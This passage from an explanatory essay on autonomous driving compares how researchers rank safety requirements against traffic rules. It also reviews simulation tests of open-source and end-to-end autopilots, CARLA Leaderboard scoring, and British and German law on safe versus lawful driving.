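| 11 | Limit acceleration, forwards and sideways | System property |
| 12 | Keep to the schedule | Neither |

Pairing each of the five system properties with each of the six traffic rules gives 30 pairs, and the system property ranks higher in 22 of them. The proposal is therefore a fair rule of thumb for this list. All eight exceptions involve either the ambulance, which outranks the safe distance, or the acceleration limits, which rank below every traffic rule.

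Both kinds of exception can affect how a car drives. In one simulation, the car was to turn left at a busy junction while an ambulance approached from behind. The car moved out of its lane to let the ambulance pass and then returned. It braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it. Halder and colleagues assumed this order for their experiment, so the count shows only how one group of engineers ranks requirements.

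### Comfort and clearance

The acceleration limits provide a counterexample to the idea that system properties always take priority. Suppose an engineer limits braking to 2 m/s² for the passengers' comfort. This is a system property, because it constrains only the vehicle's motion. The car comes round a bend at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and there is a red light 30 metres ahead. At 2 m/s² it needs 56 metres to stop, so it would pass the light at about 10 m/s. Braking at 3.75 m/s² would stop it at the line. If system properties always outranked traffic rules, the car would have to run the red light to stay within the comfort limit.

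Hardly anyone would specify a car so that system properties take priority over traffic rules. Halder and colleagues have no requirement about red lights, but they rank right of way at junctions four places above the acceleration limits. Chang and colleagues rank passenger comfort last.

Keeping clear of pedestrians is also a system property, but it usually ranks above rules about lanes and speed. A driver who sees someone walking along the edge of the road will normally slow down or move over, even if that means touching a lane marking. In Halder and colleagues' list, the fixed distance from obstacles likewise ranks above staying in lane and keeping to speed limits. Comfort belongs below most traffic rules and clearance to pedestrians above many of them, so the system properties cannot be ranked above or below the traffic rules as a group.

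Cars do not always rank comfort so low. Chang and colleagues also describe a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting comfort before the correct side of the road. (A deep puddle can also reduce grip, so the manoeuvre may have had a safety benefit.)

A supporter could answer that the proposal was meant to cover only system properties that protect people, not comfort. That would remove the red-light example, but the amended proposal ranks requirements by the harm they prevent. It would then be hard to explain why the red-light rule, which protects people in crossing traffic, should rank lower just because it is a traffic rule.

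### What people prefer

*ScenicRules* is a benchmark for testing driving programs against ranked requirements. Chang and colleagues collected 19 requirements and sorted them into seven groups, which they rank as follows by default:

1. Safety-critical requirements, such as avoiding collisions
2. Keeping to the structure of the road, for example by driving on the correct side
3. Requirements that make driving safer without being critical, such as clearance
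4. Behaving in a way that others can predict
5. Precautions against possible future dangers
6. Progress
7. Passenger comfort

Here the traffic rule of staying on the correct side of the road takes priority over clearance, a system property. This makes sense if the alternative to passing something closely is facing oncoming traffic.

They compared the order with a dataset in which people had judged pairs of possible paths in 92 driving scenarios. The data did not allow them to include progress and comfort, but with the other five groups, the order agreed with people's overall preference in 80.9% of comparisons. A typical annotator agrees with that preference only about 84% of the time, so no order suits everyone.

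Agreement rose to about 86% when the researchers kept the safety-critical group at the top but ordered the other groups separately for each scenario. Some of this gain must be overfitting, because they scored each order on the same judgements they had used to choose it. But one change has a clear explanation. In a scenario where several pedestrians walk close to the car, the default order favours an evasive manoeuvre, such as a lane change, to gain clearance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the pedestrians, not the car, caused the lack of clearance.

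The results also depend on how the researchers measure a violation. By default, the whole car must be on the correct side to comply. When they checked only the centre of the car, the preferred path changed in 69 comparisons, although the priorities were the same.

The benchmark tests driving programs on 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. Each violated requirement adds 2ᵐ to a run's score, where m is the number of requirements ranked below it, and the researchers scale the total so that violating every requirement scores 1. They tested a program with hand-written rules and one trained by trial and error. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based program averaged 0.47 and the trained one 0.25, so the rule-based program tended to violate more requirements or more important ones. Without priorities, the two would have looked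 almost equally bad, because each violated at least one requirement in more than 96% of these runs.

### Harm and fault

The harm at stake explains these rankings better than the distinction between system properties and traffic rules does, though not fully. Avoiding collisions ranks high and comfort ranks low because a collision does more harm than an uncomfortable ride. Making way for an ambulance ranks above keeping a safe following distance because a patient could die if the ambulance is delayed.

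Censi and colleagues tested a case in which a crash is unavoidable. A car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and can brake at up to 3.5 m/s². Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one driving the wrong way in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane. Both are moving towards the car at 1 m/s. If the car brakes in its lane, it hits the wrong-way vehicle at about 4 m/s. If it swerves, it has more distance to brake and hits the other vehicle more slowly, but the crash is then its fault.

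With a single requirement to keep the collision speed low, the planner swerves. When the researchers split this requirement into one for collisions that are the car's fault and one for collisions that others cause, and rank the first higher, the planner stays in its lane and crashes at a higher speed. The ranking then follows liability, even where this increases the expected harm.

Who is at fault here depends on which side of the road each vehicle should be on, which a traffic rule determines. So even the priority of avoiding a collision can depend on a traffic rule. The people who wanted the car to hold its course near the pedestrians may have reasoned similarly.

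Fixed ranks also handle harm poorly because harm is a matter of degree. In the truck example, if clearance outranks the line, the car has to move another centimetre over the line to gain the last centimetre of clearance, however little that centimetre matters. Halder and colleagues' levels reduce this problem. An engineer could instead weight the violations and add them up, but the result can be very sensitive to the weights. With equal weights, passing the truck closely and passing it widely both score 1.4, so the slightest change in the weights decides between them. Halder and colleagues avoid weights because weights depend heavily on the situation and are easy to misinterpret.

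### Who should set the order

Chang and colleagues' 19 requirements allow more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders, so someone has to narrow them down. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 requirements in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including details such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 requirements in roughly a dozen priority groups. They consider it settled only that human safety comes first. They want national or global regulations to set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate, and would leave the remaining choices to manufacturers.

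Their liability example shows why the debate is needed. Even an uncontroversial-sounding principle like "human safety first" does not settle whether a car should accept a harder crash to avoid being at fault.

*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how regulators and manufacturers could share the task of setting priorities. Regulators publish a partial order of legal concerns. Manufacturers may rank pairs that the law leaves open and add their own goals at the bottom, but they may not reverse a legal priority. An outcome counts as lawful here if no vehicle could do better under the legal order by changing only its own path. The paper proves that manufacturers' additions can remove lawful outcomes but cannot create unlawful ones.

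The method was tested on simulated ships. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea rank avoiding a collision above the duties to give way to some ships and to hold course and speed for others, but they do not rank these two duties against each other. In one encounter between three ships, each had to give way to one neighbour and hold its course for the other. All three turned to starboard and broke the duty to hold course, because keeping it would have meant giving way less well. This encounter had 102 lawful outcomes. Adding the ships' own goals left 17, and 6 remained when two of the ships also ranked the duties for themselves.

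In seven encounters with two to four ships, none of the chosen outcomes included a collision, and the legal order forced every violation. In four further tests, the researchers let one ship ignore the rules. They could identify that ship from public information in three of the tests. In the fourth, the ship had a duty to hold its course anyway, so its behaviour was lawful.

Collision avoidance comes first in the law of the sea, as it does in the proposal. But the three ships faced a conflict between two traffic rules, and ranking system properties above traffic rules does not resolve it.

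This division of labour can leave the car stuck behind the broken-down truck. Progress is the manufacturer's goal, so it ranks below every legal requirement. If the regulators' list contained only rules on collisions, clearance and the solid line, the car would wait until someone towed the truck away. To let the car pass, regulators would have to add a duty not to obstruct traffic and rank it above the solid-line rule, unless the law already made an exception for obstacles.

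A manufacturer's comfort limit on braking would likewise rank below the rule to stop at a red light. But if regulators adopted the same limit for buses to protect standing passengers from falls, they could rank it higher without changing its formula.

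## Judging safe driving and lawful driving separately

A car that crosses an empty junction on red breaks the law without endangering anyone, while one that passes a drunk pedestrian at normal speed may obey the law and still endanger the pedestrian. When test engineers, approval authorities and courts judge what a vehicle did, they can assess safety and lawfulness separately or settle for a single pass or fail.

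In their tests, Joseph Sifakis and his co-workers call a control policy (the way a vehicle sets its speed in a given situation) safe only if it both avoids collisions and respects the traffic rules. But they record which requirement a vehicle failed, so readers can still judge the two separately.

### Critical configurations

Engineers learn little from a test that no vehicle could have passed, or from one that every vehicle would pass. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first problem with AV-Fuzzer, a tool that steers simulated cars to provoke accidents. When other researchers reviewed 192 of these accidents by hand, they attributed 151 to the cars the tool controlled.

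Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore look for the hardest situations that a vehicle could still handle, which they call critical configurations. They use four manoeuvres: merging from a road with a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing a priority road at a yield sign, and crossing at traffic lights. In each, the ego vehicle can wait or go, and a stationary car blocks the road further on. In the first three, another car with priority is also approaching.

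At a yield sign, waiting is possible if the ego vehicle's braking distance is no longer than its distance to the junction. Going is possible if

V·t ≤ x_a and B(v′) ≤ x_f

Here V is the speed limit on the priority road, t is the time the ego vehicle needs to clear the junction, and x_a is the other car's distance from the junction. The ego vehicle leaves the junction at speed v′, and x_f is its distance from the stationary car at that point.

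Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, needs about 5.4 seconds from a standstill to clear a junction 24 metres long. At 80 km/h, the other car covers about 120 metres in that time. Apollo leaves the junction at about 9 m/s and then needs about 15 metres to stop. It can therefore go if the other car is at least 120 metres away and the stationary car is at least 15 metres beyond the junction.

The researchers vary both distances around these limits, using smaller steps where the vehicle's decision changes from waiting to going. Most failures occur there, so the failure rate in these tests is not the chance of failing on an ordinary drive.

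### Four open autopilots in 2024

The 2024 study tested Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of two simulators, CARLA and LGSVL. The versions tested are now old. The simulator gave all four systems the exact positions of the other cars, so perception errors did not affect the results.

At crossings the researchers checked four rules in addition to collisions:

- Two vehicles must not be in the junction at the same time.
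- The ego vehicle must not stop inside the junction.
- The ego vehicle must not enter on red.
- The ego vehicle must not be in the junction when a side road has a green light.

The paper calls all four "safety properties". They constrain where a vehicle may be, and two of them mention lights, so under the 2021 definitions they would be traffic rules.

| Manoeuvre | Test cases | Collisions | Rule violations without a collision | Software failures and blockages |
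|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 781 | Not checked | 0 |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 403 | Not checked | 879 |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 221 | 1,598 | 0 |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

In total, 27% of the test cases ended in a defect. The traffic-light tests had no crossing traffic, so there was nothing for the ego vehicle to hit in the junction. A check for collisions alone would have passed all 230 cases, although the autopilot broke a rule in 80 of them. LGSVL broke a rule in every case. In most of these, it set off on green, braked when the light turned yellow, and stopped in the middle of the junction, where it stayed until the side road had green.

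At yield signs, separate verdicts change the comparison between autopilots:

| Autopilot | Collisions | Rule violations without a collision | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| Autoware | 0.9% | 37.8% | 38.8% |
| CARLA | 9.2% | 38.2% | 47.5% |
| LGSVL | 13.4% | 44.7% | 58.1% |

By the total, Apollo and LGSVL are about equally bad. But Apollo never hit anything in 903 cases, while LGSVL had 129 collisions in 960. When Li and colleagues summarised these tests in 2025, they gave only the totals for Apollo and LGSVL, and the difference disappeared. (For Autoware their table prints 61.2%, which is the share of cases it passed.)

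Many of Apollo's violations consist of being in the junction at the same time as the other car. The Vienna Convention forbids that only if it might force the other driver to change speed or direction abruptly. If one car is about to leave a 24-metre junction as another enters at the far end, the first driver has broken the researchers' rule but may not have broken any law. The rule is closer to a safety margin than to a traffic law, and some of the "rule violations" in the table would be lawful driving that left too small a margin.

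### What a safe merge leaves out

When merging or changing lanes, the autopilots could fail only by crashing, stalling or blocking the road. The condition for a safe merge is also weaker than for a safe crossing. A merge requires only that the approaching car still has room to stop when the ego vehicle reaches the merge, while a crossing requires that the approaching car not have to brake at all.

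Suppose Apollo starts from a standstill at the merge while a car approaches at 80 km/h from 60 metres away, roughly Apollo's own braking distance at that speed. Even if Apollo immediately accelerates at its maximum of 2 m/s², the other driver has to brake at about 2.1 m/s² to avoid hitting it. That is slightly more than the 2 m/s² that Maierhofer and colleagues treated as abrupt in their German motorway rules. If the driver brakes in time, the merge counts as safe in the test, although Apollo may have failed to give way.

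Rules and collisions also lead to different answers about fault. The 2024 test software blames whichever car hits the other with its front end. In 593 of the 781 merging collisions, the car with priority ran into the merging car, so the software blamed the car with priority. Traffic law would often blame the driver who pulled out in front of it. (The result for the autopilot is the same either way, because both cars ran the same software.)

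Another weakness of LGSVL's results is that its cars appear to brake unrealistically hard. The distances that Li and colleagues calculated for its lane changes imply that the cars can stop from 80 km/h in less than 6 metres, which would take more than 40 m/s², about four times what a good car can manage on a dry road. The researchers acknowledge that some of the autopilots assume excessive braking and acceleration, which makes critical situations easier to handle. A real car might be unable to avoid a crash that LGSVL could have avoided in the simulator.

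### Passing a red-light test without looking at the light

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) applied the method to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. These autopilots use neural networks to turn camera images, and in three cases laser measurements, into a path or driving commands. Their top speeds are only 4 to 6.5 m/s, which may hide faults that would appear at higher speeds. Their behaviour varied between identical tests, so the researchers ran every case five times. In one merging case, InterFuser hit the other car once, was hit by it once, waited once and merged safely twice.

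At yield signs, none of the four systems ever waited properly. InterFuser drove into the junction even when the other car was already at the edge of the junction. LMDrive often turned right instead of going straight on, and sometimes ended up on the pavement.

InterFuser and MILE appeared to do much better at traffic lights. In these tests, the light turned yellow just as the vehicle reached the last point where it could stop. It stayed yellow for three seconds, and then every light at the junction was red for two more. InterFuser and MILE usually cleared the junction within those five seconds and passed. When the researchers tested both systems with a light that was already red, both drove through it. They ignored traffic lights and had complied with the rule in the earlier tests only because they were fast enough.

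Transfuser always stopped because it was too slow to cross. At its top speed of 4 m/s, it would have needed about 5.5 seconds to reach and cross the 20-metre junction. Two other autopilots drove on because they did not respond to the light.

The later 2025 paper calls a pass of this kind a false acceptance and gives another example. Two cars drive towards a merge at the same constant speed, and they can collide only when both are within 5 metres of the merge point. If their distances to it differ by more than 10 metres, they will not collide even if neither driver watches for the other. A test of lawful driving is therefore informative only if a vehicle that ignored the rule would fail it.

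### One score for everything

The CARLA Leaderboard takes the opposite approach and combines safety, lawfulness and progress in one number. It sends a vehicle along set routes in the CARLA simulator, through ordinary traffic and staged hazards. In version 1.0, which the developers of all four end-to-end autopilots had used, the score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor for every incident:

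| Incident | Factor |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

Very different drives can end up with almost the same score:

| Drive | Route completed | Incident factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian | 100% | 0.50 | 50 |
| Runs two red lights | 100% | 0.7 × 0.7 | 49 |
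| Runs three stop signs | 100% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 51 |
| Stops for good halfway, with no incidents | 50% | 1 | 50 |

The car that hits a pedestrian scores slightly better than the one that runs two red lights. A rulebook that gave top priority to avoiding collisions with people would always rank that car lower. Because the formula multiplies penalties, each further collision also lowers the score by less than the one before. On a completed route, the first collision with a pedestrian deducts 50 points, the second 25 and the third 12.5.

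On a set of 36 routes called Longest6, MILE and LMDrive had nearly the same score, 19.3 and 19.5, but a customer could not tell from the scores that they failed in different ways. MILE completed 91% of the route on average but had 81 collisions with vehicles and pedestrians. LMDrive had three such collisions but completed only 24%, often because it left its assigned route.

The score also does not account for who was at fault. Li and colleagues examined 104 accidents in ordinary Leaderboard traffic and found that other vehicles had caused 25 of them. In one staged hazard, the simulator gives the ego vehicle and crossing traffic a green light at the same time, to imitate drivers running a red light. If a crossing vehicle hits the ego vehicle in the side, the ego vehicle's score falls as if it had caused the crash.

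Excluding every accident that others cause would make a safety assessment too lenient. In another staged hazard, a pedestrian walks out in front of the vehicle. The researchers classify this as a violation by the pedestrian and consider such accidents hard to avoid completely. On Longest6, however, MILE crashed in 55 of 116 of these situations, while InterFuser crashed in four and Transfuser in two, and both of them also completed most of the route. MILE may not have been legally at fault, but most of these collisions were evidently avoidable.

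Counting violations separately can expose a danger that has not yet led to a crash. On the NEAT routes, LMDrive ran 2.89 red lights per kilometre, yet the researchers recorded no accidents at junctions with lights in ordinary traffic. With more crossing traffic, these violations would probably have led to crashes.

### Same speed, same distance, different verdict

A verdict on one drive counts as a verdict on the vehicle only if it also holds for similar drives. Li and colleagues compared all eight autopilots and found that for five of them, verdicts did not reliably hold across similar drives. These five sometimes passed a difficult test but failed an easier version, or waited when they had more room than in a case where they had gone. LMDrive, for example, merged ahead of a car 35 metres away. When the researchers added a second car behind that one, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both.

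Braking was also inconsistent, in seven of the eight. Apollo needs 31.7 metres to stop if it starts braking at 15 m/s, because its braking force builds up gradually. If it starts braking at 20 m/s, it needs only another 20.4 metres to stop once it has slowed to 15 m/s.

This affects the rule that a car must be able to stop at a stop sign. Suppose Apollo is doing 15 m/s, 25 metres from the sign. If it has been braking since 20 m/s, it will stop in time. If it has only now started to brake, it will overshoot by almost 7 metres. The 2021 and 2022 formulas give the same verdict in both cases because they calculate braking distance from speed alone. In real cars, braking force also takes time to build up, so an engineer who wants a correct verdict has to record how hard the car is already braking.

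According to Li and colleagues, most testing methods either ignore traffic rules or check only simple ones, such as stopping at red lights. Priority rules are harder to check because many simulators, including LGSVL, do not provide the necessary map information.

An early exception was LawBreaker, which Yang Sun, Christopher Poskitt and colleagues presented in 2022. They wrote Chinese traffic laws as temporal formulas and had a program vary driving scenarios to find different ways to break those laws. In tests of Apollo, they reported both 14 violations and 173 test cases that caused accidents, which shows that a search for unlawful driving can also find dangerous driving.

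### Safely and legally in the statutes

British law requires separate judgments of safety and legality. Under section 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Apollo had no collisions but hundreds of violations in the yield-sign tests, so a vehicle that drove that way might meet the safety condition but fail the legal one.

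Neither condition requires perfection. Unlike a temporal formula, the Act allows occasional infractions, and it leaves the acceptable level to the authorities. For safety, the Act requires the government to issue principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than average driving, since many motorists on German motorways speed or follow too closely.

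Under section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*), added in 2021, an autonomous vehicle that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must put itself into a state of minimal risk, normally by stopping in a safe place. It proposes possible manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who can approve one remotely. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it.

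In the earlier example of the broken-down truck, from the discussion of priorities, the car would stop, propose crossing the solid line, and cross once the supervisor agreed. If the supervisor ordered it to cross while a motorcycle was approaching, it would have to stay where it was. The supervisor can let the car break a traffic rule but cannot let it endanger people. This is close to ranking safety above traffic rules, except that a person has to approve the violation.

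UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, sets separate requirements for safe and lawful driving. The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it must comply with the traffic rules of the country where it drives.

### More than fewer deaths

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen call for a definition of safety that covers legal and ethical constraints as well as net risk. Some developers would judge safety by net risk alone, so that an automated fleet is safe enough if it causes less harm overall than human drivers would. Koopman and Widen reject this because low overall harm could then excuse negligent driving or a shift of risk onto vulnerable people.

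In an invented example, human drivers in a city kill ten people a year, seven in cars and three on foot. An automated fleet that replaced them would kill eight, two in cars and six on foot. Total deaths would fall by a fifth, but pedestrian deaths would double. If the fleet also failed to yield at zebra crossings, many people would refuse to call it safe regardless of the total.

Koopman and Widen's broader definition counts lawfulness as part of safety, much as Sifakis and his co-workers do. A practical advantage is that a company cannot dismiss repeated violations as a mere matter of compliance. But a broad definition does not have to produce a single score. The regulator in the example would still need separate figures for total deaths, pedestrian deaths and failures to yield.

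### One act, two verdicts

Separate verdicts are most useful when they differ. When one act is both dangerous and unlawful, they can distort the count.

The 2024 tests gave each case one result, and the simulation stopped at a collision. The 221 collisions at yield signs were therefore not counted as rule violations, although two cars that collide in a junction are almost certainly in it at the same time. Counting them as violations too would raise the total from 1,678 to 1,899, and engineers who look only at violations would no longer miss the ones with the worst outcomes.

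The Leaderboard does the reverse. A car that runs a red light and hits another vehicle receives both penalty factors, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, the same as if it had run one light harmlessly and hit a vehicle elsewhere. The record does not show that the violation caused the crash.

Under the British Act, an infraction is broadly anything that would be an offence if a human driver did it, which includes careless driving. Much unsafe driving is therefore also illegal, so the legal condition adds most to the safety condition when a vehicle breaks a rule without endangering anyone.

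Even when both verdicts are correct, they don't identify what an engineer should repair. Apollo, Autoware and MILE were all sometimes still in the junction when the side road got a green light. Apollo and Autoware had taken too long to clear the junction, which better acceleration or a more cautious decision might fix, while MILE had not responded to the traffic light at all.
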